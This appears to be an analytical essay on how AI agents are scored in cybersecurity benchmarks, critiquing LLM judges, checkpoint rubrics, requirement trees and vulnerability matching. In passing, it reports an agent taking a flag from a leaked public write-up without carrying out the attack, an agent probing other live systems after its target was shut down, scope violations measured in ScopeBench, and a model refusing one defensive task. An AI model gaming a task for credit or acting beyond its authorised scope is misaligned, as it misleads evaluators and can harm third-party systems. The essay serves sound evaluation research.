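The three runs in the appendix suggest the opposite, since each has six identical ratings. This is unsurprising for the perfect run and the hopeless one, which the researchers chose as extremes, but harder to explain for the QR code run. According to the judge's notes, the agent missed the clue that the numbers were binary, wrote an accurate script and tried more than one scanning tool. One would expect a lower rating for understanding than for technical accuracy, but both are 0.75. The judge may have made a single overall assessment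 and used it for all six ratings.

Evaluators could easily find out whether knowing the outcome affects the judge's ratings by removing the flag, its submission and any statement of success or failure from the summaries, then having the judge rate them again. Milner and colleagues took a similar precaution when they asked security researchers to check a sample of their pipeline's verdicts. They hid the verdicts, and the events that determined them, from the researchers.

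### Competence or resemblance to a write-up

The index compares the agent's work with one expert's solution, so it directly measures resemblance to that solution, and a valid alternative may score lower. To find out how often this happens, experts could identify the solved runs that took a different route and compare their ratings with those of the other solved runs. If the alternative routes were equally sound but scored lower, the difference would show how many marks a run loses for departing from the expert's solution.

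An agent can also get credit it doesn't deserve when its log resembles the organisers' write-up. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack. It found the write-up in the organisers' public code repository and took the flag from there. The run's log therefore contains the intended attack in detail, although the agent never carried it out. A judge comparing that log with the write-up could easily rate the agent's understanding of the vulnerability as excellent.

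This is probably a small problem on CTFTiny. Milner and colleagues found no executed attack or verified reasoning behind 8.6% of the flags recovered there, compared with 31.0% on Cybench, another set of challenges. Across the four sets they studied, most of the unsupported flags were exposed in the environment (151 cases), and only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

Milner and colleagues' method needs no reference solution. Code finds where the flag first appears in the log, and a judge looks for the first action that exploited the target. If the exploit came first, the flag counts as earned. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an executed attack, and human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. When the researchers counted only flags with an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the new ranking of models correlated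 at only 0.60 with the old one.

Shao and colleagues were right that solve counts leave out something important, but that doesn't show that the CCI measures it. Whether an agent exploited the target before it saw the flag is a question of fact that people can check. In a sample of 92 cases, security researchers agreed with 93.5% of the pipeline's verdicts that a flag was earned and 86.7% of its verdicts that no exploit had been demonstrated. An agent's adaptability is much harder to check.

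### Why Pro might outscore Flash

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index than Flash despite having fewer successes, 24 in 50 runs against Flash's 32. If both models' successful runs averaged 0.9 and their failed runs 0.5, Pro's index would be 0.69 and Flash's 0.76. Pro must therefore have had higher average ratings than Flash for its successful runs, its failed runs or both. The flag check can't be used to test whether those higher ratings are right, because it only separates successful runs from failed ones.

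Pro may have worked more methodically, but it may also have left a tidier log. The summarising prompt covers strategic planning and decision-making, so a model that explains its plans at length gives the summariser more to report. In the Python escape, the judge justified the perfect efficiency rating partly by noting that the agent had condensed the solution into two phases. The expert's solution had four. The apparent number of phases depends on how the summariser divides up the log, so it is a poor measure of the agent's time or effort.

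Evaluators could test this explanation by deleting the agents' stated reasoning and rating only the commands and the environment's responses. If Pro's advantage disappeared, its stated reasoning was probably the cause. Milner and colleagues had their judges label each run from actions and observations alone, so fluent reasoning could not help an agent at that stage.

The index may also give partial credit that isn't deserved. Shao and colleagues attribute the failure on the QR code to the environment, which blocked the scanning software, and they present the run as a case where the index is fairer than the flag check. But both Gemini models solved this challenge, and every other forensics challenge in CTFTiny, with the same agent framework. A competent agent could apparently get around the obstacle, which is the kind of ability the adaptability rating is supposed to measure.

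### Six factors with equal weights

When two factors barely change between success and failure, equal weights dilute the index. The gap in the index is the weighted sum of the gaps in the factors:

gap in CCI = Σ w_i × gap in F_i

Suppose reconnaissance and vulnerability understanding average 0.8 in all runs, and the other four factors average 0.8 in successes and 0.5 in failures. The index then averages 0.8 in successes and 0.6 in failures. Without the two constant factors, the average for failures would be 0.5. Those two factors carry a third of the weight but don't help separate successes from failures, and any random error in the judge's ratings of them still enters the index.

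They may still be worth keeping. Agents may do reconnaissance equally well whether they succeed or fail, and in the runs that Milner and colleagues analysed, 52% of all steps were reconnaissance and only 15% were exploitation. A developer would want to know that an agent's problems start after reconnaissance.

But the reconnaissance ratings are hard to reconcile with the judge's stated reasons for failure. "Insufficient reconnaissance" was the third most common reason, behind gaps in knowledge and trouble developing an exploit. If poor reconnaissance caused many of the failures, failed runs should have noticeably lower ratings for it. Either the ratings or the stated reasons are unreliable, or the judge applied a different standard to each.

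The reason given for equal weights, that every activity is necessary for finding a flag, also fits poorly with taking an average. An agent that fails completely at a necessary activity should score very low, but the CCI gives 0.83 to an agent with 0 for exploitation and 1 for everything else. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six ratings and takes the sixth root, would give that agent 0. It would give the agent in the worked example 0.63, close to its CCI of 0.66, so the choice matters most for agents with very uneven ratings. Efficiency also isn't necessary for finding a flag, since Shao and colleagues report that models often relied on brute force.

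How much weight efficiency should get relative to understanding depends on what the score is for. Someone assessing how dangerous a model is may not care whether it wastes commands, but a company paying for each run will. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed weights might need adjusting for other kinds of challenge. Publishing the six ratings alongside the solve rate would let readers apply their own weights.

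All of this takes the ratings as given, but there is little evidence about how stable they are. The paper and its appendices report no figures for agreement with human experts, no repeat ratings of the same run and no ratings from a second judge. The paper also warns that changes to the criteria in the prompt can "drastically alter scores".

### A judge from the same family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate output from its own model, or from related models, higher than its quality justifies. It is an obvious concern here because the judge and the top-ranked agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, belong to the same model family, but Shao and colleagues did not test for it.

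A judge that gives its own model the top rating isn't necessarily biased, since that model may have done the best work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two possibilities with gold judgments, which stand in for the true quality of each answer:

self-preference = judge's rating of its own output − gold rating of the same output

If a judge scores its own answer 0.8 and the gold rating is 0.7, the difference is 0.1. A judge that is lenient to every model would also show a positive difference, so an evaluator needs to check how it scores other models' work too.

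*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Counting how often each judge chose itself might not have revealed this bias. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so removing the models' names from an agent's log would probably not help much.

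Self-preference varies by judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but found almost none in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own work. Unfortunately, Shao and colleagues name two different judges. If the judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, this result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't carry over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bias in *Play Favorites* was small, comparable to a difference of 0.02 in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias of that size would matter only when two agents' scores are close.

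For CTFJudge, the relevant question is whether a judge favours its relatives, because the judge and the agent were different versions of Claude. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Play Favorites* found no such preference in the Llama and Mistral families.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.
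- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured their family's answers about as much as their own, but the calculation included each judge's rating of itself, so it can't isolate the preference for relatives.
- *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference when judges used rubrics, as CTFJudge's judge in effect does.

The tests on image models found self-preference both with and without reference answers, so giving the judge an expert's solution may not prevent it. CTFJudge's summaries may reduce it. The same model rewrites every agent's log before the judge reads it, which should even out differences in style, and *Beyond the Surface* identifies style as one influence on self-preference.

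Self-preference can't be the whole reason Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first, because the model also solved the most challenges, and code checked the flags. Self-preference could still have widened the model's lead in the index. It is a poor explanation for Pro's advantage over Flash, since both are Google models and neither is related to the judge.

A second judge from an unrelated model family would directly test for self-preference. Suppose the Claude judge gives a Claude agent 0.82 and a Gemini agent 0.70, while the second judge gives them 0.74 and 0.68. The gap between the agents is 0.12 with the Claude judge and 0.06 with the second judge, so the estimate of self-preference is the difference, 0.06. The second judge should come from a company with no agent in the comparison, or its own preferences could distort the result. Milner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol label every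 run for this reason, and the two judges' results were close.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index with a similar design, which measures how much of the company's AI research its own AI performs. The same problem is more direct here because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so Claude was in effect judging its own share of the work.

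Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

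The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has itself rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 according to how far current systems automate them. Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt and has asked for corrections.

Unlike the CCI, this index doesn't rate how good the work was. But it depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between "close direction" and "supervision", because most of the work falls just below that line. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the judge rates one AL3 item in ten as AL4 but never rates an AL4 item as AL3. A true AL4 share of 19% would then appear as 26%.

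The increase since February is better supported than the level. If half of the work was already at AL3 in February and the judge used the same standard then, the February result of under 1% means that the judge wrongly promoted fewer than one AL3 item in fifty. An error rate that low is far too small to explain the August figure, but the rate could have grown. Agents write more of the records as they do more of the work, and a judge may overrate an agent's work when it reads the agent's own account of it.

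Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal data, who would monitor this index among other measures. They could have people, or another company's model, rate a sample of the same records.

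An outside review of the wider question has already shown that such checks may be hard to publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

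## Checkpoints and requirement trees as scoring rules

Some evaluators break the task into many small yes-or-no questions about observable events and add up the answers, rather than giving broad ratings like those in the CCI. They do this because two experts might disagree about whether an agent's adaptability deserves 0.5 or 0.7, but would probably agree on whether it logged in to the server. This method still gives partial credit, and anyone who doubts a verdict can check it against the log.

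### DeepRed's checkpoints

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the agent has at most 60 steps to attack a virtual machine with deliberate flaws. It works from a second machine running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools.

The researchers took the checkpoints for each challenge from a public write-up of its solution. Typical checkpoints are identifying a service, recovering credentials, getting a first shell (command-line access to the target) and gaining administrator rights. The agent can use any tool, because only the result counts. Its score is the share of checkpoints it completes, averaged over three runs of each challenge.

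The best of the ten agents, running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints, and the worst, running Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag of any challenge, so they would probably all have scored zero if only final flags counted.

Every checkpoint counts equally and agents mostly complete the early ones, so a score of 35% doesn't mean the agent got about a third of the way to a solution. If a write-up describes the scanning in four steps and the break-in in one, an agent that only scans can get most of the marks. A write-up can also leave out steps or describe only one of several routes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge these risks but say they found no alternative routes in the runs they graded by hand.

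*PentestEval* (2025) relies less on one person's account. Three penetration testers attack each scenario independently until they succeed. Five experts then review and retest the solutions, and vote when solutions conflict. This takes much more expert time than copying steps from a write-up.

DeepRed's checkpoints also only add marks for getting closer to the flag, so an agent can't lose marks for probing systems other than the target. In one run, the researchers shut down the target machine, but the agent scanned the local network and began probing other live systems.

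### Judging from a summary

Like CTFJudge, DeepRed summarises each log before judging it. One model writes the summary, and another uses it to mark each checkpoint as passed or failed. This takes a few minutes per run. Human raters needed several hours at first and just under an hour once they knew the challenges.

To validate the method, Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran three agents twice on each challenge, which produced 60 trajectories. Two of four raters labelled each one without knowing which model had produced it. The raters agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.78 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.819, so the checkpoints were clear enough for people to apply. The researchers then compared the human labels with those from 12 combinations of summariser and judge. The average kappas were as follows:

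| Judge | Summaries by Gemini 3 Flash | Summaries by GPT 4.1 Nano | Summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

The summariser mattered at least as much as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result when it used Gemini's summaries, but its kappa fell by almost half when it used GPT 4.1 Nano's.

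A judge that reads only a summary of the log cannot credit evidence the summary omits. The only proof that an agent got a shell may be one line of output among thousands. If the summary leaves that line out, even a perfect judge will mark the checkpoint as failed, and so will a second judge that reads the same summary. If the summariser keeps the evidence for 90% of completed checkpoints and the judge recognises 95% of those, the overall sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

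A summary can also add false evidence. Every five steps, DeepRed prompts the agent to reflect and plan, and the summariser sees the resulting notes. An agent may write that it will use a recovered password to log in as administrator, then fail to do so. The summariser could wrongly report that the login happened.

### Why a negative kappa needs explaining

Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute the negative kappas to weak summaries that erase or distort technical evidence. Erasure alone can't explain them, because a judge given empty summaries would fail everything or guess, and either would put kappa around 0. A kappa well below zero means the judge tended to pass the checkpoints that humans failed and fail those that humans passed. If the judge and the humans each passed a quarter of the checkpoints but never the same ones, kappa would be −0.33, the lowest value in the table.

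Checkpoints come in order, and agents complete the early ones more often, so a judge can agree with the correct labels more than chance would predict without reading anything. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints, and half the runs complete only the first while the other half complete the first four. A judge that always passed the first two and failed the rest would have a kappa of 0.57 across all the checkpoints.

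Chance is unlikely to explain such low values, although the four results aren't independent, since all four judges read the same summaries. It is more likely that the summariser reported plans as achievements, or that a software error swapped passes and fails. The weakest judge, GPT 4.1 Nano, had the kappa closest to zero. This fits both explanations, because a better judge would follow a misleading summary more faithfully. The researchers have released the logs and summaries, so someone could check by comparing a few logs with their summaries.

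### How far the validation reaches

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that language models can label checkpoints "closely enough to support scalable benchmark evaluation". The models' best kappa was 0.72, not far below the 0.78 between humans. But the order of the checkpoints raises both figures, as the judge that reads nothing shows, so it would help to know the kappa on the real data for guesses based only on order.

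The researchers also chose the best of 12 pairs using the same labels that they used to report its quality. This probably inflated the chosen pair's kappa by a few hundredths, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if three pairs had a true kappa of 0.68 and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.04, the highest of the three would average about 0.71. Testing the chosen pair on separate labelled trajectories would have removed this bias.

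A bigger problem is that the human-labelled trajectories came from Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku wasn't in the final benchmark. Eight of the ten benchmarked agents therefore had no human-labelled trajectories. A judge's errors can differ a lot between agents, as the earlier web-agent results showed. Four of the unlabelled agents scored between 20% and 22%, so a small difference in error rates could change their order. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 13-point lead is safer because it is large and the validation included that agent's logs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which also uses subgoals to judge agents, reports agreement with humans separately for each of four agent models. The same check would be useful for DeepRed.

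If a judge is at least as likely to pass a completed checkpoint as an uncompleted one, its raw score can't be lower than the share of uncompleted checkpoints it wrongly passes. Nemotron's raw score was 5%, so the judge wrongly passed at most about 5% of the uncompleted checkpoints in Nemotron's logs. That share may have been higher for agents that wrote more convincing plans.

### A tree of requirements

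In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell and colleagues grade how an agent behaves as well as how far it gets. Their rubric is a tree. At the top is the penetration test as a whole, which splits into broad requirements such as respecting the agreed scope. These split again until each one is a statement that the judge can mark true or false, for example that the agent never interacted with a particular machine. These final statements are the leaves of the tree, and they fall into three categories:

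- **Operational objectives** cover results, such as moving from one user's account to the server that controls the network.
- **Operational security** covers discretion, such as checking for security software and not starting processes unnecessarily.
- **Tradecraft and thoroughness** covers persistence, such as trying several techniques before giving up.

Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and every node above it is a weighted average of its children:

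node score = Σ (w_i × s_i) / Σ w_i

Here s_i is a child's score and w_i is its weight, which the rubric's designers choose and the judge doesn't see.

The agent, running GPT-4.1, tried to gain administrator rights in Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows machines. A separate run of the judge graded each leaf. The judge had tools to list the agent's tools, search the inputs and outputs of the agent's calls and save notes, instead of a summary. This keeps the original evidence available, but the judge still has to look for it.

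The experts who supplied the reference verdicts had also helped to write the requirements, so they knew what each one meant. Some judges misread them. One requirement prohibited brute-forcing credentials and named a tool that guesses logins, but some models failed the agent for cracking password hashes, which a penetration tester would treat as a different activity. Another prohibited repeating scans unnecessarily, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed the agent for scanning too little. A separate leaf already covered thoroughness, so the agent lost marks twice.

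Caldwell and colleagues fixed both problems by rewriting the requirements, and the judges' F1 scores improved. But wording that works for the study's three trajectories may cause new misunderstandings on a fourth.

The human reference may also be less certain than the graders' unanimity in *PentestJudge* suggested. Caldwell's group later had five people label 100 trajectories for *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within scope. All five agreed on only 68, and Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.64.

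### What an F1 score hides

The best judge in *PentestJudge* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.83. A judge that answered at random got 0.49. In terms of counts, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requirements the judge correctly passes, FP the number it wrongly passes and FN the number it wrongly fails. F1 leaves out the number it correctly fails, so a judge can have a high F1 even when it gives far too much credit. If an agent meets 80 of 100 requirements, a judge that passes all 100 has an F1 of 0.89, despite wrongly passing the 20 that the agent didn't meet.

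The published 0.83 can't be an ordinary F1, which always lies between precision and recall, because the precision was 0.85 and the recall 0.84. It is probably an average, perhaps of one F1 for passes and another for fails. The judge that passes everything would get only 0.44 on that measure. But the average still doesn't show which way a judge leans. Here are two judges grading an agent that met 50 of 100 requirements:

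| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly passed | 49 | 34 |
| Wrongly passed | 16 | 1 |
| Correctly failed | 34 | 49 |
| Wrongly failed | 1 | 16 |
| Average F1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Raw score | 65% | 35% |

Both judges would tie for first place in *PentestJudge*, and both would be wrong about the agent by 15 points in opposite directions.

The overall figure also conceals large differences between categories. These are the F1 scores of four of the 13 judges and their average cost for grading one run:

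| Judge | Overall | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |

Objectives dominated the rubric, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first mainly because it was good at them. But objectives are also the requirements that code could most easily check. GPT-4.1 was far better on operational security, where evaluators need a judge more. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly suggest using different models for different categories.

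### Can a cheaper model judge a stronger agent?

Caldwell and colleagues argue that checking a penetration test may be easier than performing one, because inexpensive models judged GPT-4.1's runs fairly well. Kimi K2 matched GPT-4.1's overall F1 as a judge at about a third of the cost. Their argument is plausible for many leaves, because checking whether an account name appears in a log takes much less skill than breaking into the account.

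The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one agent attempting one task three times, and a model's price is only a rough guide to its ability. Kimi K2 did well partly because it used the search tools better than the other open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a poor example of a successful cheap judge, because its F1 for operational security was only 0.06. Its overall score is also higher than its score in every category, which suggests that the researchers calculated the two differently or made a mistake. The agents of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.1, and a weak judge might not recognize what they do.

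Each judge graded every run five times, and its results varied little, so Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a majority vote of repeated gradings would not help much. This consistency also means that most of the errors were systematic, and systematic errors don't cancel out when an evaluator adds up the leaf scores.

### From a wrong leaf to a wrong score

In a simple sum of ten checkpoints, one wrong verdict always changes the score by 0.10. In a tree, the effect depends on where the leaf is. A leaf's influence is its share of its branch multiplied by that branch's share of the level above, and so on up to the top. Consider ten requirements in three branches of equal weight:

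| Branch | Leaves | Effect of one wrong leaf in a flat sum | Effect in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Operational security | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Tradecraft | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

If an agent meets everything except the two security requirements, its true score is 0.80 in the flat sum and 0.67 in the tree. If the judge wrongly passes one of the two, the flat score rises to 0.90 and the tree score to 0.83. The same mistake inflates the tree score more because the security branch's weight is split between only two leaves. A designer who gives security a large weight but only two requirements should make sure that the judge grades those two accurately.

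Errors can also be correlated. If DeepRed's summariser leaves out the agent's first shell, the judge may fail that checkpoint and three later ones that depend on it, which lowers the score by 0.40 in a ten-checkpoint challenge. But a fixed order of checkpoints makes some errors detectable without human labels. Each DeepRed challenge has a single route, so when a judge fails the fifth checkpoint and passes the sixth, at least one of those verdicts is probably wrong.

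Using several judges may not fix errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked three language models' verdicts on 84 items that a different kind of judging model had misjudged with high confidence. The language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected.

How evaluators combine the leaves seems to matter less than the leaves themselves, as long as they use some kind of average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judge's verdicts the same and changed only the weights and the hierarchy, and neither change consistently improved accuracy. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) added rules under which success elsewhere can't make up for certain failures. Its scores matched the reference scores more often than weighted averages did on all four datasets where judges scored single answers. These results are compatible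 because a reweighted average still lets a good result offset a bad one.

### When one violation decides the result

Staying in scope is an obvious case for a rule under which good work elsewhere cannot offset a violation. *ScopeBench* applies this rule strictly and counts a whole trajectory as a violation if it contains one forbidden call. Such a rule is very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge checked 100 harmless calls separately and had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would wrongly flag 39% of clean runs, assuming the errors were independent. A missed violation often matters less, because the judge may catch another in the same run.

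Caldwell and colleagues rely less on the judge by making the flag in each of their 30 tasks reachable only through a forbidden action. Any agent that submits the flag has therefore broken the rules, and code can prove it. Code found 227 violations this way, and a judge that read the remaining trajectories reported 331 more. In 46 of those, the flag appears in the agent's log although the agent never submitted it, which confirms the judge's verdict.

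On the 100 trajectories with human labels, this judge had an F1 of 94.3%. It caught all 74 violations but also flagged 9 of the 26 clean runs, so its specificity was only 65.4%. All its errors therefore counted against the agent. Eight of those nine runs had also been flagged by one or two of the five annotators, so many were borderline.

The researchers had access to those labels while developing the judge, so an expert labelled another 100 trajectories without seeing its verdicts. The judge caught all 36 violations, and its specificity, adjusted to match the full set of runs, was 90.5%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimated share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 stayed in scope from 70.0% to 77.4%. This is much better evidence than an F1 score alone, although it relies on one expert's labels.

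### Partial credit for incident response

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies checkpoints to defensive work. An agent receives a copy of a hacked computer's disk and the alerts from its security software, then writes reports on what happened and how to repair the damage. The benchmark has ten such computers and 280 checkpoints written by experts. Each checkpoint is worth up to 3 points for finding a problem and up to 2 for planning the repair, so the judges have to grade degrees of success.

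Three judges from different companies score every checkpoint, and the final score is their average. Any two judges gave the same score only 72% to 75% of the time. To check the average, a security expert who couldn't see the judges' scores graded 60 checkpoints, with ten trajectories for each. The expert and the judges had an agreement of 0.94 on weighted kappa, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Their scores differed by 0.15 points on average, with the judges slightly stricter. The check covers all ten computers, but one expert's grades can't show how much human graders would disagree with one another.

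The ranking depends heavily on how refusals are scored, a choice unrelated to the judges' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 came first out of 23 models, with an average of 72.4% across finding and planning, but it refused to work on one of the ten computers on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would have lowered its average to about 65% and put it seventh.

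## Matching audit reports to known vulnerabilities

Experts wrote SecRespond's checkpoints for the benchmark. For a security audit, evaluators can often use an existing list, because human auditors have examined the same code and published the vulnerabilities they found. A detector gets the code without the list and writes a report, and a judge then decides which of the known vulnerabilities the report contains.

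OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), most of the vulnerabilities come from Code4rena, where auditors compete to find flaws for prize money. In the benchmark's Detect mode, GPT-5 acts as the judge. It reads the auditors' description of a known vulnerability and the agent's report, then decides whether the report identifies that vulnerability. The Detect score is the share of known vulnerabilities that GPT-5 decides the report identified.

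Each item the judge scores is therefore a known vulnerability, not a finding in the report. If the code has three known vulnerabilities and the report contains 12 findings, the judge gives three verdicts, and most of the findings can't affect the score.

### What counts as the same vulnerability

A finding matches a known vulnerability if it has the same location, cause and consequence. One of the EVMbench tasks, the Coinbase Smart Wallet, shows why all three matter. The wallet keeps a numbered list of owners, and a function called removeOwnerAtIndex deletes the owner at a given position. The wallet accepted a signed request for a removal without checking which blockchain it was meant for. Since the list can differ from one chain to another, someone could resend the request on a second chain and delete the wrong owner. Here is how four hypothetical findings about that function compare:

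| Finding | Location | Cause | Consequence | Same vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can resend a removal on another chain and delete the wrong owner | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| The function doesn't check who is calling it, so a stranger can delete an owner | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Someone can resend a removal on another chain, but this only wastes fees | Right | Right | Wrong | Partly |
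| A long list of owners makes the function too expensive to run | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The second finding is the hardest for a judge to assess, because it names the right function and the right harm. But a developer following it would add a check on the caller, and the resent request would still work. A judge can test for a match by asking whether fixing what the report describes would also remove the known vulnerability. In the re-evaluation of EVMbench described below, only one of 26 agent configurations found this flaw. The fix recommended in its report, identifying the owner directly instead of by position, is the one the developers made.

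The location is easier to check, but a strict rule about it can reject good findings. An auditor could reasonably place the wallet's flaw in the removal function or in the code that exempts that function from the check on chains. A judge that accepted only the removal function would give too little credit to an auditor who named the exempting code.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the rule. It contains 95 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) in eight open-source projects. To match a CVE, a finding must identify the same code path, root cause and security impact, and also the same condition that an attacker would need to control. The judge can answer "match", "partial", "no match" or "insufficient evidence", and only a match counts towards the main score. The judge isn't shown which detector wrote the finding.

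Counting partial matches as hits can change the results a lot. When Simecek and colleagues had the judge score 645 findings that an earlier filter had discarded, it labeled 70 as matches and 28 as partial matches. Including the partial matches would raise the number of hits by 40%. The ratio may differ for findings that weren't discarded, but publishing both counts lets readers see the effect. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts against human ones, so it is also unclear how closely its verdicts follow the four conditions.

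A benchmark that scores only yes-or-no verdicts on whether code is vulnerable can't detect when a model has the wrong cause. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore requires each model to give a root cause as well as a verdict, and a GPT-5 judge grades the reasoning separately. The test set pairs the vulnerable code for 114 CVEs with the patched code. If a model calls the patched code vulnerable but its reasoning doesn't mention the flaw that the patch removed, the answer doesn't count as a false alarm about that flaw. This is sensible, since the patched code may have other flaws.

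### Matching by type and by rank

Some evaluators match findings without a judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) tested 15 models on short contracts, each built around one known type of defect. Their classifier turns text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It compares the defect name in a finding with the names on the researchers' list, and if no name is similar enough, it compares the definitions as well.

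After several changes, the classifier agreed with human labels in 92% of cases. Susan and colleagues had labelled about 4,000 findings from six models by hand. Accuracy passed 80% once they accepted near misses, such as "Gas Costly Pattern" for "Gas Costly Loops" (gas is the fee for running a contract). It rose to 88% when they dropped three types of defect that the classifier handled badly, and to 92% when they added synonyms for the remaining types. They appear to have made these changes using the same labels that produced the final figure, so accuracy on new findings may be lower. The 92% also doesn't show whether the errors mostly gave models too much credit or too little.

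This method checks the type of defect but not its location. That is enough for a short contract with one planted defect. But a real project can have two access-control flaws in different functions, and the method would credit a detector that reported a third, nonexistent one.

Scores can also reflect the order of the findings. In *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) present SmartAuditFlow, an auditing system that includes a language model to evaluate the finished reports. They score the system with measures also used for search engines. Top-N accuracy counts a hit if the right answer is among the first N results. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1/r over all tasks, where r is the position of the first right answer. A report that lists the known vulnerability third counts as a hit for top-five accuracy but not for top-one,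 and its reciprocal rank is 0.33.

Ranking penalizes false alarms that come before the true finding, which fits how developers read a long report. It still requires a matching rule to decide which finding is the right one. Wei and colleagues report 100% accuracy on common benchmarks, but a reader would need to know N and how strict the match was to interpret that figure.

### A judged mode and a programmatic one

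EVMbench also has an Exploit mode, which doesn't use a judge. The agent tries to drain funds from contracts on a private copy of a blockchain. Code then replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances. An agent that drains only some of the funds gets partial credit. OpenAI wrote custom graders and searched for ways an agent might cheat.

A programmatic grader doesn't accept a plausible explanation in place of a working attack, but it has limits of its own. It replays transactions one after another, so it can't test attacks that depend on precise timing, and its private blockchain starts clean instead of copying the state of a live one.

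Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated both tests in late February and early March 2026. The original study had tested 14 configurations of model, agent software and reasoning setting, and they tested 26 in Detect mode and 15 in Exploit mode. Detect mode covered 120 vulnerabilities from 40 projects (OpenAI's announcement gives 117), and Exploit mode covered 24 vulnerabilities in 16 tasks. The best Detect score was 57 out of 120, or 47.5%, close to the 45.6% in the original study. Four of the models show how far the two modes can disagree:

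| Model | Detect score | Detect rank, of 26 | Exploit score | Exploit rank, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 58.3% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 4 | 32.0% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 6 (tied) | 61.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 26 | 45.8% | 4 (tied) |
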